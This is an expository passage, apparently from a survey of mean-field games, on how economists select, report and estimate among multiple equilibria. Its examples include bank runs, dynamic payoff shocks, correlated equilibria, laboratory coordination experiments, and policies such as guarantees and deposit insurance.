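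Uniqueness can also rest on assumptions other than noisy signals. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) shows that a condition by Morris, Shin and Yildiz yields uniqueness with a continuum of players too. The condition concerns how sure players are that everyone regards all ranks in the population as equally likely, and how sure they are that others are sure of this. Whether depositors or currency traders hold such beliefs is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer when they all watch the same prices.

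### Payoffs that change over time

Equilibria can also be removed without private information. In *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000), workers choose between two sectors, one of which becomes more productive as more people work in it. With the payoffs of the investment game, a person who is investing earns θ + L − 1 per unit of time, where L is the share of people investing. Everybody sees θ and L, but people can change their choice only at random moments, which arrive at rate δ. If θ never changes, both "everybody moves to investing" and "everybody moves out" are equilibria for a range of starting points.

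Frankel and Pauzner let θ follow a Brownian motion. The equilibrium is then unique for shocks of any size:

1. If θ is high enough, a person invests even when expecting everybody who chooses later to stay out. For each L, this gives a boundary value of θ.
2. A person exactly on the boundary now knows that θ will spend some time above it before the next chance to choose, and that others will invest at those times. Investing is then strictly better, so the boundary moves down. Repeating the step leads to a limiting boundary Z.
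3. Start from values of θ so low that staying out is always best, and slide a copy of Z upward until somebody on the copy is indifferent. Call this point A, and let B be the point on Z with the same L.
4. People at A and B expect the same future changes in θ and, since the two boundaries have the same shape, the same path of L. If the copy were still below Z, the person at B would face a higher θ at every moment and so gain more from investing. But both are indifferent, so the copy must coincide with Z.

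A public coin toss, which created extra weak equilibria in the majority game, has no effect in this model.

The boundary has a simple form when the shocks are very small. If people discount the future at rate r and a = r/δ, they invest when θ exceeds

(1 + a − aL)/(2 + a).

For a = 1, the cutoff is ⅔ if nobody is investing and ⅓ if everybody is, so between these values the outcome depends on how many people are already investing. If people are very patient or can revise very often, a is close to 0 and the cutoff is about ½ for every L.

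*Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) explains why ½ appears again. In its model, people meet in random pairs and receive a payoff from each meeting. When chances to revise are frequent, half of the people someone meets before their next chance chose earlier, and a share L of these invest. The other half choose later. From the boundary, the population soon starts moving steadily toward either everyone investing or no one investing. It moves up at a speed proportional to 1 − L, the share not investing, and down at a speed proportional to L, and the probabilities of the two directions are in the same ratio. The later choosers therefore invest with probability 1 − L, so the expected share of investors among the people met is ½L + ½(1 − L) = ½.

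The shocks must be able to make either choice dominant eventually, and they must be persistent and frequent. If they were rare, everybody could move out between shocks, and the next one might come too late to reverse the movement. The result still holds if θ jumps occasionally, provided it also has a Brownian part. In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy extend the result to seasonal and mean-reverting shocks. The survey *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions* applies the model to joining a social network, whose appeal depends on its quality and on how many people use it. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that players have to make complicated calculations, trust others to make them too and agree on the details of the random process.

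### Compared with common noise in a mean-field game

These models use randomness in different ways from the common noise that earlier sections added to a mean-field game:

| | Private signals | Payoff shocks with rare revisions | Common noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | Each person's estimate of θ | θ itself, over time | The population's position |
| Who observes it | Only that person | Everybody | Everybody |
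| What uniqueness needs | Extreme values of θ and imprecise public information | Extreme values of θ and delays in revising | Shocks that move the population in every direction that matters |
| What survives as the noise vanishes | The risk-dominant choice, if public information is unimportant | The same choice if people are patient, otherwise one that depends on L | Minimisers of the potential in the solved games |

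Payoff shocks and common noise work more similarly than the table suggests. In the game on a line, where players want to end on the side where the population ends, only one equilibrium exists if the population starts far enough from zero. Common noise can carry the population into that region, just as payoff shocks can carry θ to a value at which one choice is dominant. In both cases, what people would do there affects their choices long before the population or θ gets there.

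The selected equilibria also agree where the games are comparable. At θ = ½ neither choice is riskier, and under the formula for small payoff shocks, people invest exactly if more than half already do, for any a above 0. The initial majority therefore wins, as in the majority game. Away from ½, a large enough payoff advantage overrides the majority. Which kind of noise to use depends on what is uncertain in the application. People may be unsure how good a new messaging app is, while commuters know how unpleasant traffic is but can't predict how many cars will be on the road.

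### Bank runs as a mean-field game of timing

Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016), in *Mean field games of timing and models for bank runs*, model a bank run in which a continuum of depositors choose when to withdraw. The bank's assets have a randomly fluctuating value B(t), but would bring only L(B) in a hurried sale. Total deposits are 1, and the bank promises interest above the market rate but can pay withdrawals only up to a total of L(B). Each depositor sees B plus a private error. The shocks to B are common noise, and the private errors affect only what depositors know, as in a global game.

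If every depositor sees B exactly, the game with finitely many depositors has only one equilibrium, in which they all withdraw when L(B) falls to 1. Before that, the bank could pay everybody at once, so waiting a little longer earns extra interest without risk. If a hurried sale brings 80% of the assets' value, the run starts when the assets are still worth 1.25 times the deposits, and everybody gets their money back. Carmona (2020), in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, calls this highly unrealistic and expects depositors with imperfect information to wait longer.

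With private errors, an equilibrium exists if earlier withdrawals by others always make waiting less attractive. If payoffs are also continuous, there is an earliest and a latest equilibrium, as in submodular games. These two equilibria bound the time of the run but do not determine which equilibrium occurs.

The bank run itself appears to fail the condition. Suppose that in one scenario 40% of depositors have withdrawn by noon and nobody else is withdrawing, while in another 30% have withdrawn and many more are doing so. Waiting another minute costs more in the second scenario, even though fewer people have withdrawn. Carmona and colleagues prove that a payoff that depends only on the share who have already withdrawn can meet the condition only if it is constant.

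Without the condition, they prove that weak equilibria exist when payoffs are continuous and depositors have full information. They also link these equilibria to games with finitely many depositors, much as Lacker does for other games. An earlier version of the paper extended these results to depositors with partial information, but the proof was flawed. The theorems therefore don't cover depositors who know only their own signals. Rochet and Vives, by contrast, had used such signals to prove that the equilibrium is unique in a static bank-run model.

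Private signals are not enough to select an equilibrium. In the bank-run game of Nutz, San Martin and Tan, clients have private signals but know their distribution. In a large population they can therefore work out how many others have high signals, and several equilibria remain. In a global game, the signals are readings of the same unknown θ, so clients are unsure about the distribution of other people's signals.

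That uncertainty makes the dynamic problem difficult. Shmaya and Ziliotto (2024), in *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games*, study players who learn about a fixed unknown state from a stream of private signals, and point out that the players' beliefs lie in an infinite-dimensional space. In a bank run, the unknown asset value also changes over time, and depositors who can see withdrawals learn from those too.

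## Prediction when several equilibria remain

A modeller who can't justify any rule for selecting an equilibrium in a model of a bank run or a new messaging app still has to make a prediction. One option is to report every outcome the model allows.

### Reporting every equilibrium

*Set Values for Mean Field Games* (Iseri and Zhang, 2021) defines the set value of a game as the set of values of all its equilibria. Each value gives a player's expected cost from every starting state. For the majority game with T = 2 and 60% of players starting in +1, the set contains the three pairs of costs, for players starting in +1 and −1, from the earlier comparison of equilibria. Without a selection rule, the modeller can say that players who start in −1 gain at least 0.07, but players who start in +1 might gain 0.90 or lose 0.05.

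If a forecaster always picks one equilibrium, the forecast can change even though nothing unexpected has happened. Predicting a set also avoids this problem. In the version of the majority game where lopsided populations harm everybody, M² is added to every player's cost. With 80% starting in +1 and T = 2, the equilibria end at 0.95, −0.21 and −0.74, with average costs of 0.086, 0.071 and 0.285, so the rule of lowest average cost picks −0.21. If the population follows this forecast until 0.65 units of time are left, 51% are still in +1. From there, another equilibrium leads to −0.09 at a remaining cost of 0.005 instead of 0.023, so the rule now picks that one. Players who saw the change coming would have left +1 more slowly from the start, and 64% of them would still be there with 0.65 units of time left.

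Iseri and Zhang prove that the set value is consistent over time. For any distribution that the population might have reached by a later time r, each member of the set at r can serve as the final cost of a shorter game that stops at r. The equilibria that count are those of the shorter game that bring the population to that distribution. Their values, over all such distributions and final costs, are exactly the set at the start. In the example, the equilibrium at −0.09 belongs to the later set, but it doesn't contribute to the earlier one because players who expected it would not arrive at 51%.

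*Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* (2020) gives the corresponding theorem for finitely many players. The theorem requires strategies that can depend on the history of the game, and Iseri and Zhang note that it generally fails if strategies depend only on current states.

Iseri and Zhang build the set from approximate equilibria and then let the permitted error shrink to zero. A set built from exact equilibria can change abruptly when the costs change slightly, and it may be empty. In the earlier example of a player who must move at velocity +1 or −1, no best response exists, but some strategies have costs arbitrarily close to zero, so the set value is zero.

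They also prove that the set values of N-player games converge to the set value of the mean-field game if players use the same kind of strategies in both. But the N-player majority game has approximate equilibria near all three final means, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them. A modeller can use it to predict the behaviour of players who ignore very small gains.

Averboukh and Mayorga (2026), in *Mean field game value multifunction*, prove a converse for players with individual noise in a periodic space. Suppose each starting time and distribution is assigned a set of values. If this family of sets is closed, has the right final costs and reproduces itself over short time intervals, the sets contain only equilibrium values. A modeller can therefore check proposed sets step by step, without solving the game over the whole horizon.

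### Signals that people can coordinate on

The list of equilibria becomes longer if players can act on signals. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator, such as a traffic light, draws a strategy for every player from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player their own. The distribution is an equilibrium if each player wants to follow their instruction when the others follow theirs.

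Campi and Fischer (2020), in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, extend the idea to mean-field games with finitely many states and time steps. The mediator draws a population path together with a recommended strategy for the representative player. This is a correlated solution if

- a player who knows the recommendation, but not the path, cannot lower their expected cost by doing something else;
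- given the path, the player's state at each time has the distribution that the path describes.

The path can also be random in a weak mean-field equilibrium, but there players observe the path so far and receive no private messages. In Campi and Fischer's setting, weak equilibria are the special case in which the recommendation never varies.

Private messages can produce paths that no ordinary equilibrium has. In Campi and Fischer's example, players start evenly split between +1 and −1 and the game has two steps. In each step a player changes state with probability ½, or with probability ¼ if they pay to hold on. After each step a player receives the population's mean if they are in +1 and minus the mean if they are in −1. The mediator picks one of four paths with equal probability:

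| Mean after step 1 | Mean after step 2 | What half the players are told |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 5/32 | Pay to hold on to +1 in both steps |
| 1/8 | 0 | Pay to hold on to +1 in step 1 only |
| −1/8 | −5/32 | Pay to hold on to −1 in both steps |
| −1/8 | 0 | Pay to hold on to −1 in step 1 only |

The mediator tells the other half never to pay. Players told "hold on to +1" can work out the path and find it worth paying. Players told "never pay" think both sides are equally likely to win, so they have no reason to pay. Everyone follows the advice if holding on costs less than 1/16 in the first step and 5/64 in the second.

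If everybody knew the mean would be 1/8 after the first step, holding on to +1 would be worth at least 1/16, so every player in +1 would pay and the mean would be 1/4 instead. A public coin toss between ordinary equilibria therefore can't produce these paths.

Signals can matter even when the ordinary equilibrium is unique. *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier, 2023) studies countries that can reduce their emissions. All countries benefit from the average reduction, but each pays for its own and loses reputation if its reduction differs from the average. In the only ordinary equilibrium, average emissions don't fall.

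In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each country decides whether to commit to the mediator's advice before hearing it. Here the mediator draws a random speed for the average reduction and reveals it only to countries that have committed. A country that refuses has to guess the speed, so it strays from the average and loses reputation. For one of their numerical examples, their formulas give an average payoff 4.45 higher than in the ordinary equilibrium. A planner who could direct every country would raise it by 7.22. They prove that no coarse correlated equilibrium can match the planner's payoff unless the planner's solution is already an ordinary equilibrium. If straying from the average didn't hurt a country's reputation, the mediator couldn't improve on the ordinary equilibrium.

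Coarse correlated equilibria can also arise without a mediator. If players keep adjusting until none of them would have done better by playing one fixed strategy throughout, their combined play over time approximates such an equilibrium. A forecaster who lists only ordinary equilibria may therefore miss the long-run behaviour of people who learn in this way. *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) uses this kind of learning, as well as linear programming, to look for the best coarse correlated equilibria.

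### Odds near a tie

When researchers know which equilibria large finite games approach, they can forecast the probability of each one. In the N-player majority game, the initial majority keeps its lead, so the outcome depends on which state starts with the majority. If the players draw their starting states independently with mean 0.02, each starts in +1 with probability 0.51.

| Number of players | Majority starts in −1 | Exact tie | Population ends mostly in −1 |
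|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 8% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The last column splits ties equally between the two sides, by symmetry. With T = 2 and 10,000 players, the forecast is a 0.977 probability that about 93% of players end in +1 and a 0.023 probability that about 7% do. Averaging the two outcomes would be misleading, especially near an even start, where the average would be about 50%.

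The odds depend on the starting mean times √N, which is 0.2 in the upper row and 2 in the lower. If this product is much below 2, the forecast should be split between the two sides. If it is much above 2, the initial majority almost always wins, but the forecaster still has to know which side has the majority. In a population of a million with a starting mean of 0.02, the majority is almost certainly at +1, yet a poll of 1,000 people would show a majority at −1 about 26% of the time.

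These odds also depend on the starting states being independent. If news or weather shifts everyone's probability of starting in +1 together, with a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of a majority for −1 stays near 42% however large the population is.

In the games solved so far, each side of an exact tie has probability ½. In a symmetric one-dimensional example by Cecchin and Dianetti, the smallest and largest equilibria share the probability. Repeated best responses from the lowest and highest forecasts would then find both outcomes a forecaster needs to report.

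### What groups of people do

Experiments can show which equilibria people reach when theory permits several. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. It is an equilibrium for everybody to choose the same number, whichever it is, but each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and only 70 cents if all choose 1. In the first round, 31% chose 7. By the tenth, 72% chose 1, although players saw the lowest number in their group after each round.

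This is strong evidence against payoff dominance in large groups, but the game is an extreme case because one cautious player lowers everybody's earnings. A 1991 experiment by the same researchers is closer to mean-field games, where one player's caution hardly matters. Groups of nine again chose numbers from 1 to 7, but the payoff depended on the group's median and the player's distance from it. In every session, the median was the same in the last round as in the first. That fits the majority game, where the start determines the outcome.

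Group size also affects which equilibrium players reach. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, note that pairs in Van Huyck's experiments reached the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, whereas groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practising efficient coordination in another version of the game. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that groups that started large never coordinated efficiently, but groups that started small and added members who knew the group's history could do so.

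Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested global games on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people. Each person made 160 choices between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one. The risky option paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, and the number needed fell as Y rose. In 13 sessions everybody saw Y, and in the other 12 each person saw only a private signal within 10 points of it.

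In the most common design, when the safe option paid 50, both "everybody plays safe" and "everybody takes the risk" were equilibria for Y between 50 and 76. Under payoff dominance, players should take the risk when Y is above 50. Under Morris and Shin's simple rule, which treats every number of risk-takers among the others as equally likely, they should take it from 64. When everybody saw Y, groups settled on cutoffs between these two values. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), which contains the final results, reports that with private signals the cutoffs were closer to the global-game solution.

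In these experiments, cutoffs were about as predictable with public information as with private signals, although in theory public information allows several equilibria. When payoffs changed, cutoffs moved in the direction that global-game theory predicts, but the theory's exact numbers were wrong. Forecasts of how behaviour will respond to a change may therefore be more reliable than forecasts of its level. In later experiments on one-shot coordination games, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) again found that group behaviour was fairly predictable, but no Nash equilibrium described it.

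Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023) used a bank-run game with public announcements that carried no information about payoffs. Players can use such announcements, known as sunspots, to coordinate, as they can use the public coin toss in the majority game. When the better equilibrium was risky enough, groups larger than ten always settled on the worse one and never coordinated on the announcements, unlike groups of ten. This is a reason to doubt that a mediator could steer a large population with messages alone, although even these groups were tiny compared with the populations that mean-field games describe.

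Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their earlier place in the size ranking within about 20 years, as if there were only one equilibrium. Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American towns that grew up where traders had to carry boats around waterfalls. Those places are still unusually densely populated, although nobody has needed to carry boats there for a century or more, which suggests that several patterns were possible and history determined which one arose.

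### Estimating a model with several equilibria

Economists can often estimate such a model without knowing how people select an equilibrium. In 2001 William Brock and Steven Durlauf analysed binary choices, such as whether to stay in school, by people who want to do what their neighbours do. Let a choice be +1 or −1, let h measure the private advantage of +1 and J the pull of the neighbours' average choice m. With a standard distribution of tastes (the logistic), the average must satisfy

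m = tanh(h + J·m).

If h = 0 and J = 1.5, m can be 0.86, 0 or −0.86. So 93% of people may choose +1 in one neighbourhood and only 7% in an identical one. A researcher who left out the neighbours' influence would conclude that people in the two places had very different preferences.

The researcher can estimate h and J because each neighbourhood is already in an equilibrium and its m is observable. Given m, the probability that one person chooses +1 depends only on h + J·m, so comparing people in neighbourhoods with different m reveals both h and J. But m may also reflect something unmeasured, such as better schools, whose effect would look just like the neighbours' influence.

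Predicting the effect of a policy is harder, because the policy may change which equilibria exist. Suppose a subsidy raises h from 0 to 0.1. If a neighbourhood at 7% stays near its old equilibrium, it moves only to 10%, so data from small subsidies would show almost no effect. But at h = 0.21 the low equilibrium disappears, and the neighbourhood jumps to 96%.

When even the observed equilibria don't determine the parameters, researchers can report the range of values that fit the data. Elie Tamer developed this approach, known as partial identification, for games between firms that decide whether to enter a market. In the investment game, suppose that investing pays θ − J(1 − l), where l is the share who invest, and that θ is known to the players and varies evenly from −0.5 to 1.5 across countries. Everybody invests if θ is above J, nobody invests if θ is below 0, and either can happen in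 between. The share of countries in which everybody invests therefore lies between (1.5 − J)/2 and 75%, for J up to 1.5.

If the researcher observes a share of 60%, J must be at least 0.3. Assuming the cutoff selected by precise private signals, θ = J/2, would give J = 0.6 exactly, but the extra precision would come from the selection rule, not the data. If people always reached the better equilibrium, the share would be 75% for every J, which is inconsistent with the observed 60%.

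### Policies that don't depend on the selection

A regulator can also use the whole set, by comparing policies on their worst equilibrium. Suppose the regulator wants the majority game to end in +1, perhaps because that state is a cleaner technology, and the population starts evenly split with T = 2. A bonus for ending in +1 has the same effect as setting the built-in advantage h in the biased version of the game to half the bonus. The bonus therefore has to exceed 0.62 to remove the equilibrium in which most players end in −1, and the regulator then has to pay it to nearly everybody.

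| Policy | Equilibrium final means | Average payment per player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0, −0.87 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 0.89, −0.14, −0.84 | 0.19, 0.09 or 0.02 |
| Bonus of 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Guarantee | 0.87 | 0 |

The guarantee in the last row means that anybody who ends in +1 will be at least slightly better off than anybody in −1, whatever the others do. Suppose the guaranteed advantage is 0.1. Even if players expect to rely on the guarantee, those in −1 switch fast enough to bring the final mean to 0.17. Being in +1 is then better by 0.34 without any payment, so the guarantee isn't needed. The only equilibrium left is the one at 0.87, and the regulator pays nothing. Deposit insurance works the same way in Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 bank-run model. Depositors who know their money is safe have no reason to run, so the insurer never has to pay.

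The size of the promise needed depends on the middle equilibrium, even though the finite games never approach it. If only 40% start in +1, the middle equilibrium ends at 0.07 and the promised advantage must exceed about 0.13, twice that value. With a promise that large, the only remaining equilibrium has 92% in +1. A smaller promise leaves an equilibrium in which the regulator does have to pay.

The guarantee costs the regulator nothing only if players believe it. If they don't, and a population that starts evenly split ends at −0.87, the regulator owes each player who ended in +1 about 1.8, nearly three times the bonus that would have removed that equilibrium.
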